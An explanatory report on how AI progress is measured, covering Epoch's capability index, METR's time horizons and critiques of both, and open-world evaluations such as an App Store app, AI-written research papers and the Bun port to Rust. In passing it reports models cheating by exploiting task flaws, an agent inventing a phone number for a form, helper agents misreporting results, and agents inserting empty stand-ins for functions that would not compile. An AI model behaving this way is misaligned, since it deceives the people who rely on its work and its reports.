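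Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a value on its index means nothing by itself, but it describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a 10-point gain is equally "impressive" wherever it occurs. This is true in one sense, because on a given benchmark a 10-point gain multiplies the odds of success by the same factor at any level. But the gain may not take equal effort or be equally useful at every level, and people who talk about the speed of progress usually have effort or usefulness in mind.

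Some findings don't depend on the scale. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3, a level that OpenAI's best model had passed in March. By these estimates, K3 was about four months behind, and this gap would be the same on any scale that keeps the models in order. A sudden change in the speed of progress would also appear after any smooth change of scale, because the new scale multiplies the speeds just before and just after the change by the same factor, which leaves their ratio the same. A gradual speed-up can depend on the scale, since another scale could turn the curve into a straight line.

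### The 2024 acceleration

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of progress by fitting two straight lines, one after the other, to the capabilities of frontier models (the best available when they came out). They also estimated the date of the change from the data, and got April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 of the paper's units a year before that date and by 0.689 a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI puts the increase at from roughly 8 ECI points a year to roughly 15, using data that go back to December 2021 but are very uncertain before 2023.

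Ho and colleagues tested their procedure by simulating models whose progress suddenly sped up. They generated the models' scores on tests that grew harder at a steady pace, and gave the procedure only those scores. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months if all models had sped up. More noise made detection much slower. When they simulated progress with no acceleration, the procedure falsely detected acceleration in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54%.

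A false-alarm rate of 38% is high. Even if the procedure never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a reader's probability of a real acceleration from 20% to about 40%. The historical result also fell just short of the researchers' threshold of a twofold change. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which should then be confirmed with other evidence.

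Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provided some of that evidence, using a more demanding test. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted later results. It did this for the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. They brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast.

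A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

There is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming, but the exact factor is much less certain. Several smoothly rising curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the data don't establish that the change was sudden, and a gradual change can look larger or smaller on another scale. Even on Epoch AI's own scale, the factor depends on which rates are compared. In its September 2026 update, Epoch compares 14 points a year for reasoning models with 6 for other models, which gives a ratio of 2.3 rather than 1.95.

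### Faults and gaps in the underlying data

Combining many tests averages out the quirks of each one, but it can't remove a fault that they share. If newer models are more likely to look up answers on every coding test, the copying raises the index. Faulty tasks can lower it. The equation assumes that a strong enough model can reach 100%, so when broken tasks hold every model below 85%, the flaw in the test can appear in the fit as a limit in the models. Ho and colleagues also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the models would have answered no new questions.

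The researchers had only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, even after dropping every model with three or fewer scores. The gaps aren't random. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the private questions. Fable 5 also refused some prompts on other tests, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when evaluators counted those answers, and much lower when they counted refusals as failures.

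Comparisons across several years depend on chains of shared tests, since few models from 2023 were run on the tests that matter in 2026, and this makes the results very uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which is more than a year's progress at the pace of that time, and any error in that score changes the estimate of how slow progress used to be. The difficulty of a new benchmark is also hard to estimate when nearly every model scores close to zero, because the data don't show the capability level at which scores begin to rise. Ho and colleagues suspect that they have overestimated how hard such benchmarks are.

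A single number also hides differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra topped the ECI in September 2026 and led on mathematics, but not on software engineering. The selection of tests favours mathematics and reasoning, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can use the same automatic checking to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, so progress may have sped up less in work that can't be graded automatically.

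Finally, old scores change because Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and tests. It had added seven more benchmarks by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, ProPakistani reported Epoch's score for Fable 5 as 161, and by September it was 162.5. That 1.5-point shift equals more than a month of frontier progress, so comparing a score from an old article with one from a new article can suggest a speed-up or slowdown that never happened. On 4 November Epoch also changed its statistical method. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the new version gives sounder estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

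### Two readings of 2026

GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in mid-September. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the top two places, but neither met Epoch's standard for an employee when Epoch tried them on its own work.

People who think progress is fast but steady can point to how closely the scores have followed a straight line. The frontier rose about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5, and at about the same rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's trend, fitted to models released up to June 2026, put the frontier at 165.3 on the day Astra came out, less than a point below Astra's score.

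The main evidence for a second acceleration is METR's judgment that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. Epoch's public scores partly support this. Anthropic's releases gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and about 22 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 (June 2026). Some of the later gain was catching up, because Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5 and Fable 5 took the lead.

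The rate of progress at the frontier as a whole did not double. If it had doubled in October 2025, the frontier would have been near 178 when Astra appeared, 12 points above Astra's actual score. Steady progress is a better fit for models released up to September. The public index leaves out models that companies have trained but not released, and progress may not have been steady for those. Anthropic and OpenAI calculate versions of the index themselves, but outsiders can't check a score for a model they can't use.

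New releases will slowly help to distinguish between the two readings. Epoch's trend reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. If progress doubled in speed in September 2026, the frontier would not leave that range until about February 2027. For a fair comparison, Epoch would also have to recalculate the range with its new method. Companies could shorten the wait by publishing when each model finished training, which would show whether internal progress is faster than the steady pace of releases.

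Results outside mathematics and code would show how general any acceleration is. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for particular fields. Most of these keep each test's difficulty and slope from the main index and re-estimate each model's capability using only that field's tests. If only the mathematics and programming indices began to rise faster, the most likely explanation would be better training on problems with checkable answers. To detect a wider acceleration, evaluators would need tests of work that is harder to check, covering a broad range of difficulty, and would have to run both new models and those from 2024 and 2025 on them.

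## Measuring AI by the length of tasks it can complete

Unlike Epoch's index, METR's time horizon has a natural unit, hours of work. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which means it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled humans about 12 hours. The horizon doesn't measure the model's own running time, which may be much shorter.

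### From timed tasks to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest 66 were single steps that took people one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 took from one minute to 30 hours. For example, converting data from one format to another took about an hour, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster took eight hours. The last seven were eight-hour problems in machine-learning research.

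METR then had skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. This kind of average suits quantities that differ by large factors. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks because they had no human times for them.

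Next, each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and a computer marked every run as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fitted this curve:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function that Epoch also uses for its index, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, so h is in minutes or hours, whereas Epoch has to estimate a benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores.

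Finally, METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. A straight line on this scale means a constant doubling time. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, and the fitted doubling time was 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240).

The time a task takes humans predicted models' success rates well, accounting for about 80% of the variation. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make mistakes, so it needs to be able to recover from them. In a sample of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failed runs, while OpenAI's later model o1 had done so in only 2 of 32.

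### A worked example

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original values for that model as 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two numbers fix the whole curve. The log-odds of success are 0 at 50% and ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 at 80%. Going from 289 minutes down to 27 takes log₂(289 / 27) = 3.42 halvings. The slope is therefore 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.4 for each doubling of task length. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate:

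| Success rate | Task length on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The last row comes from the far end of an assumed curve, where METR has little data, so it is not a finding about Opus 4.5. Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates jumped between tasks shorter than a minute and longer ones, which a smooth curve can't reproduce, and they said they had too few tasks to measure horizons with confidence at success rates such as 95%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take hundreds of tasks with almost faultless grading, because one broken task in a hundred would account for all the failures that a 99% success rate allows. Anyone who uses METR's chart to claim that AI agents are, or are not, 99% reliable at tasks of some length is relying on the assumed shape of the curve.

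The choice of success rate can also change which model is ahead. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in the same month as Opus 4.5, had original time horizon estimates of 173 minutes at a 50% success rate and 32 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5 was well ahead at 50% but slightly behind at 80%.

Much of the uncertainty in METR's figures comes from the shallow slope of 0.4. Raising a success rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, as much as halving the length of the task. So if a model passes 60% of the tasks near its true horizon instead of 50%, its estimated horizon doubles. With only a dozen or so tasks of that length, a model can easily reach 60% by luck.

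### The series so far

In January 2026 METR (2026) recalculated the horizons with a larger set of 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more, up from 14. The main values since 2019 are:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Version of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | Original (2025) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | January 2026 |
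| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | After the March 2026 correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early version, tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | May 2026 |

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on where the trend line starts. In the January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows by a factor of roughly 4, 7 and 17 a year. Extending the first and last of these lines for two years gives horizons that differ by a factor of more than 20. A later start fits recent models better, but it uses fewer models, so errors in the newest and least certain values affect the line more.

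In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its calculations, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. A 20% cut undoes a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the rate since 2024, so the correction matters far less than the choice of starting date.

METR's current values come from the 20 November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The same report says the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is equivalent to about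 tenfold growth a year.

Two rough checks give similar rates. If Astra's 50% horizon is a work week of 40 hours, the frontier rose from 12 hours to 40 between February and September 2026, doubling every four months. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, this also gives a doubling every four months. The agreement offers only limited support, because the rule of thumb comes from METR's own data and the first check compares values from two different sets of tasks. Still, all three figures suggest that public models have kept improving at about their post-2024 pace. None suggests a further acceleration in 2026, though METR's margins of error are so wide that it could miss a modest one.

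### The shortage of long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) attributes the very wide interval for Opus 4.6 to the model's success on some of METR's hardest tasks. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had.

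Timing people on new long tasks is expensive. Thirty tasks of 40 hours each, with three successful human attempts per task, would take 3,600 hours of skilled work, more than all the attempts in the original study. METR can avoid much of this expense by estimating how long a task would take a person, but any error in the estimate then affects the measured horizon. An evaluator who estimates a week for a task that really takes three days will overstate the horizon of every model near that level.

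Cheating causes a separate problem, because METR has to decide how to count runs in which a model exploits a flaw in the task. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and said its figures were not robust. Suppose that at some task length a model honestly completes 40% of tasks, cheats on 30% and fails the other 30%. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure and 57% if the evaluator discards those runs. With a slope like Opus 4.5's, the first two rates imply horizons that differ by a factor of more than eight.

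### Tidy tasks and human timers

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI systems might soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic, drawing much of his evidence from METR's own paper. A computer can score every task, which rules out most work that requires judgement about what makes a good result. The agents don't have to coordinate or compete with anyone. They rarely have to conserve a limited resource, and few of the tasks penalise mistakes.

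Kwa and colleagues tried to find out how much this matters. They rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But their performance on messier tasks improved at a similar rate to their performance on the rest, with no sign of levelling off. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks progress has been confined to the tidiest problems, but a weaker reply to Witkin, because even the messiest of these tasks had a goal that a computer could check.

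The November update adds work that calls for judgement. Models had to design evaluations and score philosophical arguments, and they scored the arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a longtime critic of such evaluations, called the move to more creative tests a welcome change, according to Newsroom America. Data from inside companies also suggest that models are limited, with Naam putting the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

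Witkin also complains that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample of people. For tasks longer than a minute, METR had 286 successful attempts, or three to four for each task it timed. The times also depend on who is chosen. On a set of problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. If the same ratio held for the main set of tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work by someone who already knew the project. This shorter time is the relevant one for an employer who wants to know whether an agent can replace an experienced member of staff.

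An error of this kind changes the level of the horizon but not necessarily its growth rate. If every human time is five times too long, every model's horizon is five times too long, and the doubling time stays the same. The measured growth rate is wrong only if the error varies with the length of the task. This may have happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from the same period. One possible reason is that the engineers who estimated the SWE-bench times had in mind someone familiar with the code, and so underestimated the times for easier tasks more than those for harder ones.

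*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take on each task, which METR treats as exactly known. It accounted for the small number of attempts, failed attempts and tasks whose length METR had only estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and an error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis is one blogger's work, and AI wrote nearly all the code, but the code is public.

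METR may also have introduced a bias, still untested, by giving its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would have finished them faster than the people who timed the easy ones. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and METR would have understated the speed of progress. Witkin is right that the hours on METR's chart are not a reliable measure of ordinary working time, but the results are good evidence of how fast AI agents are improving at software tasks that a computer can check.

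### A 50% bar, and only software

In May 2026, METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm online, and Gary Marcus raised two objections in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. First, he argues that the 50% success rate used to measure the horizon is low, and that generative AI's main problem has been reliability. Second, METR's chart covers only software development, so a 16-hour horizon gives no assurance that a model could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

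METR's 80% horizons partly answer the first objection. In the original study, they were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. The two have since moved less evenly. Between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon roughly tripled, from four hours to 12, while the 80% horizon rose only from 41 to 70 minutes. According to Naam, Mythos Preview then reached about four hours at 80%. If both horizons double every four months and the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays any given task length by 8 to 13 months. A delay of that size is substantial for a business but makes little difference in a dispute about decades, though nobody has measured the delay for 99% reliability.

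The people METR timed also succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or 51%. This makes a 50% rate more impressive than Marcus suggests, though the comparison somewhat favors the models, because an employee who gets stuck can usually ask a colleague or come back to the problem the next day.

Marcus also makes the useful suggestion of comparing models by their 80% horizons. METR can still measure this horizon when a model does too well on its tasks to measure a 50% one, so the older tasks can continue to separate models. He adds that much recent progress probably came from tools such as code interpreters, not from larger models. This matters for predicting where the next gains will come from, but it doesn't reduce the measured capability, because METR tests a model together with its harness.

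The second objection is valid, since Kwa and colleagues themselves found that horizons can differ by a large factor between fields. METR's series is evidence about software and machine-learning tasks, and treating it as a measure of general intelligence requires other evidence.

### Exponential or S-shaped

Part of the exponential shape comes from how METR chose its tasks. Their lengths run from one second to 30 hours, a range of about 17 doublings. If the tasks are spread evenly over those doublings, and each year's models complete a fixed number more of them than the previous year's, the time horizon will grow exponentially. A sceptic can therefore describe the same results as a linear rise in the share of tasks solved. Both descriptions are accurate. The exponential one is more useful to someone who cares about hours of human work, but it doesn't show that the models' underlying ability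 is growing exponentially.

The usual alternative to an exponential is an S-shaped curve, on which growth speeds up until a midpoint, the inflection point, then slows towards a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such a curve to METR's values for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth had already begun to slow. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile. They did not claim to have made a rigorous forecast themselves, and they allowed that exponential growth might continue.

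Ge and colleagues' comparison of errors is weaker evidence against METR's line than it looks. They measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR fitted its line to the horizon's logarithm. A 30% error is 1.5 minutes on a five-minute horizon, or about 2 when squared, but 52 minutes on a 173-minute horizon, or about 2,700 when squared. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and the growth from seconds to minutes before 2024 hardly affects it. Ge and colleagues also judged each curve on the data used to fit it, and they say some of their comparisons are not rigorous.

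The single S-curve was wrong, because later models have exceeded its ceiling. The curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of about two hours, so it levels off at around four hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within a few months, and later models have gone further.

The second model in the paper is harder to dismiss. In it, an AI's horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning ability that developers have added since late 2024. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves, each starting after the last, can grow roughly exponentially until the final one passes its midpoint, and then levels off. If this model is right, growth continues only while researchers keep finding new techniques. The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. METR's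 November figures show no slowdown, but the June midpoint is too recent for them to rule one out.

Data from the early part of a trend can't show whether growth will stay exponential or level off, because an S-curve starts out almost identical to an exponential. An S-curve with ceiling L has the form L × eˣ / (1 + eˣ), and the matching exponential is L × eˣ. The S-curve falls short of the exponential by the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling the shortfall is 10%, much smaller than the error in METR's values. Even halfway up, the S-curve is only a factor of two below the exponential. Someone who predicts a plateau can therefore always say that it lies just ahead, so the prediction is informative only if it comes with a ceiling or a date. A good exponential fit so far is also no evidence that the ceiling is far away.

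### Comparing money instead of time

A time horizon doesn't measure how much an attempt costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's proposed alternative, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to make quick, cheap gains and then stall, while people keep making progress as the budget grows, so the agent is better value below the horizon and people are better value above it.

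METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

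Six models then started from the record of March 2026, each with up to $10,000 per run to spend on computing and the model. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the human rate, a 1.5% gain would cost $3,750, so an agent that stops improving there can't be better value than people on any larger budget. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original.

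This method improves on a time horizon by measuring the size of an improvement instead of counting successes and failures, and by including the cost of experiments, which can be a large part of the cost of AI research. But its first result is fragile. The human cost is very uncertain, since it depends on two people's memories and a model's guesses, and the contributors said that most of their time went on ideas that failed. METR also compared the cost for agents, which started from a highly optimised program, with an average human cost over the contest's whole history. If a 1% gain costs people more now than it did in 2024, METR has underestimated both the human cost and the agents' horizons. METR could check this by estimating the human cost of only the most recent records, and by running GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than both models that made progress.

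## Long real-world projects given to AI agents

METR's time horizons and most benchmarks rely on tasks that a computer can score. To learn about longer and messier work, some researchers now give an agent a single large project in a real setting, study closely what it does, and assess it using both human judgment and automatic tests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) named this method "open-world evaluation".

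### How open-world evaluations differ from benchmarks

Kapoor and colleagues list five criteria:

- The agent works in a live setting, with real users, services or platforms.
- The task would take a person days or weeks, and its steps depend on one another.
- There is one task, or a handful, rather than hundreds.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
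- The verdict rests mainly on a close reading of the agent's log, not on a single score.

An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five. Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into a form a computer can run. Kapoor and colleagues count this as an open-world evaluation even though the agents worked in a sealed-off environment.

They argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what agents can do. Training on similar tasks can raise scores faster than usefulness, but an agent can also fail because of a usage limit or a CAPTCHA that a person could clear in seconds. Benchmarks also have to be cheap to run. The compiler cost about $20,000, and nobody could afford hundreds of tasks at that price, so benchmarks may miss what agents can do with a large budget.

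A pass rate counts each run only as a success or a failure. The log records the agent's actions and reasoning, so a reader can also find shortcuts, recoveries from mistakes and invented facts. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), so even a careful reader will miss some of this.

### An app for the App Store

For their own experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the certificates, forms and review process than in the programming. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. In about 45 minutes, it wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

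The run cost about $1,000. The agent spent $25 of that on building and submitting the app, and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. People stepped in four times because of approval requirements or a crash in the harness, and once after the agent lost track of login details the team had given it.

A benchmark would have recorded the experiment as a success, but the team learned from the log that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The agent had also found, without prompting, a cheaper way to check for Apple's reply, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The app has a sound switch that does nothing and a badly formatted screenshot on its store page. Apple's approval is weak evidence of quality, because Apple approved the app despite these flaws. Apple also raised no serious objections, so the experiment didn't test whether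 the agent could deal with a rejection.

### Two research questions and two rejected papers

In July 2026 many of the same researchers tried a much harder kind of project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished research paper. The researchers who wrote that paper then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

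Other developers have tested AI-written papers by sending them to conferences for blind review. Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Conference decisions also depend partly on luck. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

The team took two research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS. The first was whether researchers could break a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers set in training. The second was how to raise an alarm when a model for tables of data became less accurate on new data, before the correct answers were available. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw for six days, with $3,000 for model use, further credit for computing and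 full access to the web. It could also send its drafts to AI reviewers.

The authors rejected both papers. The personality paper scored 2 on a six-point scale, and the alarm paper scored 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen objected that the alarm paper tested a few ideas that failed and concluded that no idea of that kind could work.

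The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical fault that people had to fix was a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Both reviewers also found the agents' initial ideas similar to their own early approaches.

The agents went wrong when those ideas ran into trouble. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs. Kirgis and colleagues identified five failings:

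- Poor judgement about what counts as publishable research. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data.
- Uncreative responses to criticism. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, often for the same faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- Failure to start again. The alarm agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that no such alarm was possible.
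- Poor use of time and money. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and chose a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- Forgotten instructions. Both final papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The team found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and they caught five cases of their helper agents making up or misreporting results.

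Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They tested only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They also co-authored the evaluation, whose core team includes people well known for doubting that recursive self-improvement is imminent. Such bias might lower a paper's score by a point, but it can't explain the hand-picked data or the broken page limit. A bigger weakness is that no human researcher worked to the same six-day deadline. The original authors had far longer and used much more computing power. The study shows that the agents fell short of a top conference paper, but it doesn't show that a person would have done better in a week.

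To check whether the OpenClaw harness had caused the failures, the team gave the alarm question to a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own Codex harness. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for testing or writing up the best one. It found a suitable real dataset, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial ones. But it made no original contribution either, so the harness alone doesn't explain the failures.

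Stronger models have come out since, and the team couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The weakness may well persist. When models designed evaluations for METR's November update, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

### The port of Bun

The most impressive success of the same summer was the translation of Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun has over 22 million downloads a month, and Rust rules out many of the memory errors it suffered from. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, did the translation with an early version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product.

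The original program had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on it at once, and the port took 11 days in May 2026. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's public history, counts 1,009,257 lines of Rust. Bun says the model use cost about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, three years of full-time work would cost about $900,000, more than five times as much. This comparison relies on Sumner's estimate of three engineers and leaves out his own time.

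Sumner did a lot of work himself. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns in the code, tested the process on three files, and monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. When they began undoing one another's changes, he altered their instructions. Later they put empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't compile, and he tightened the rules for the AI reviewers that checked every change.

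Above all, Sumner could tell when the job was finished. Bun's existing tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so he could use them to check that the new version behaved like the old one. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. He merged the new code into the main project once every test passed on every platform, with none deleted or skipped.

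Bun's developers have since found and fixed 19 faults that the port introduced and the tests missed. One was a temporary value Claude had left in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects hit that limit. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's protection against memory errors is weaker.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of Sumner's account. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, repeated a test in which the old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds. The new version stayed below about 120 megabytes for 4,096 rounds. Sumner wrote that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had used the new version since June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026)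 announced the full release on 20 August. Bun says this version fixes over 2,900 issues, but the figure covers all work since version 1.3.0, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the port.

### Why automatic checks matter so much

| | iPhone app | Research papers | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Publish a simple app | Answer an open question well enough for a top conference | Keep the same behaviour in a new language |
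| Check | Apple's review | No automatic check of quality, only AI reviewers' opinions | Compiler and about 60,000 existing tests |
| Human help | Five interventions, one due to the agent | Bug fix, extra day, request for clearer writing | Preparation and close monitoring by an expert |
| Model cost | About $1,000 | Under $1,500 each | About $165,000 |
| Other attempts | Two rehearsals | At least two pilot runs | False starts reported, earlier trials unknown |
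| Later inspection | Works, with visible defects | Both rejected | In wide use, 19 known faults fixed |

The Bun port had better checks than the research projects, but it also had a stronger model, far more money and an expert steering the agents. Comparing the two can't show which of these differences mattered most. Comparing different parts of the same research run is more informative, because the model and budget were the same. The agents did well at engineering, where crashes and error messages alerted them to problems, but badly at judging whether a result was worth having.

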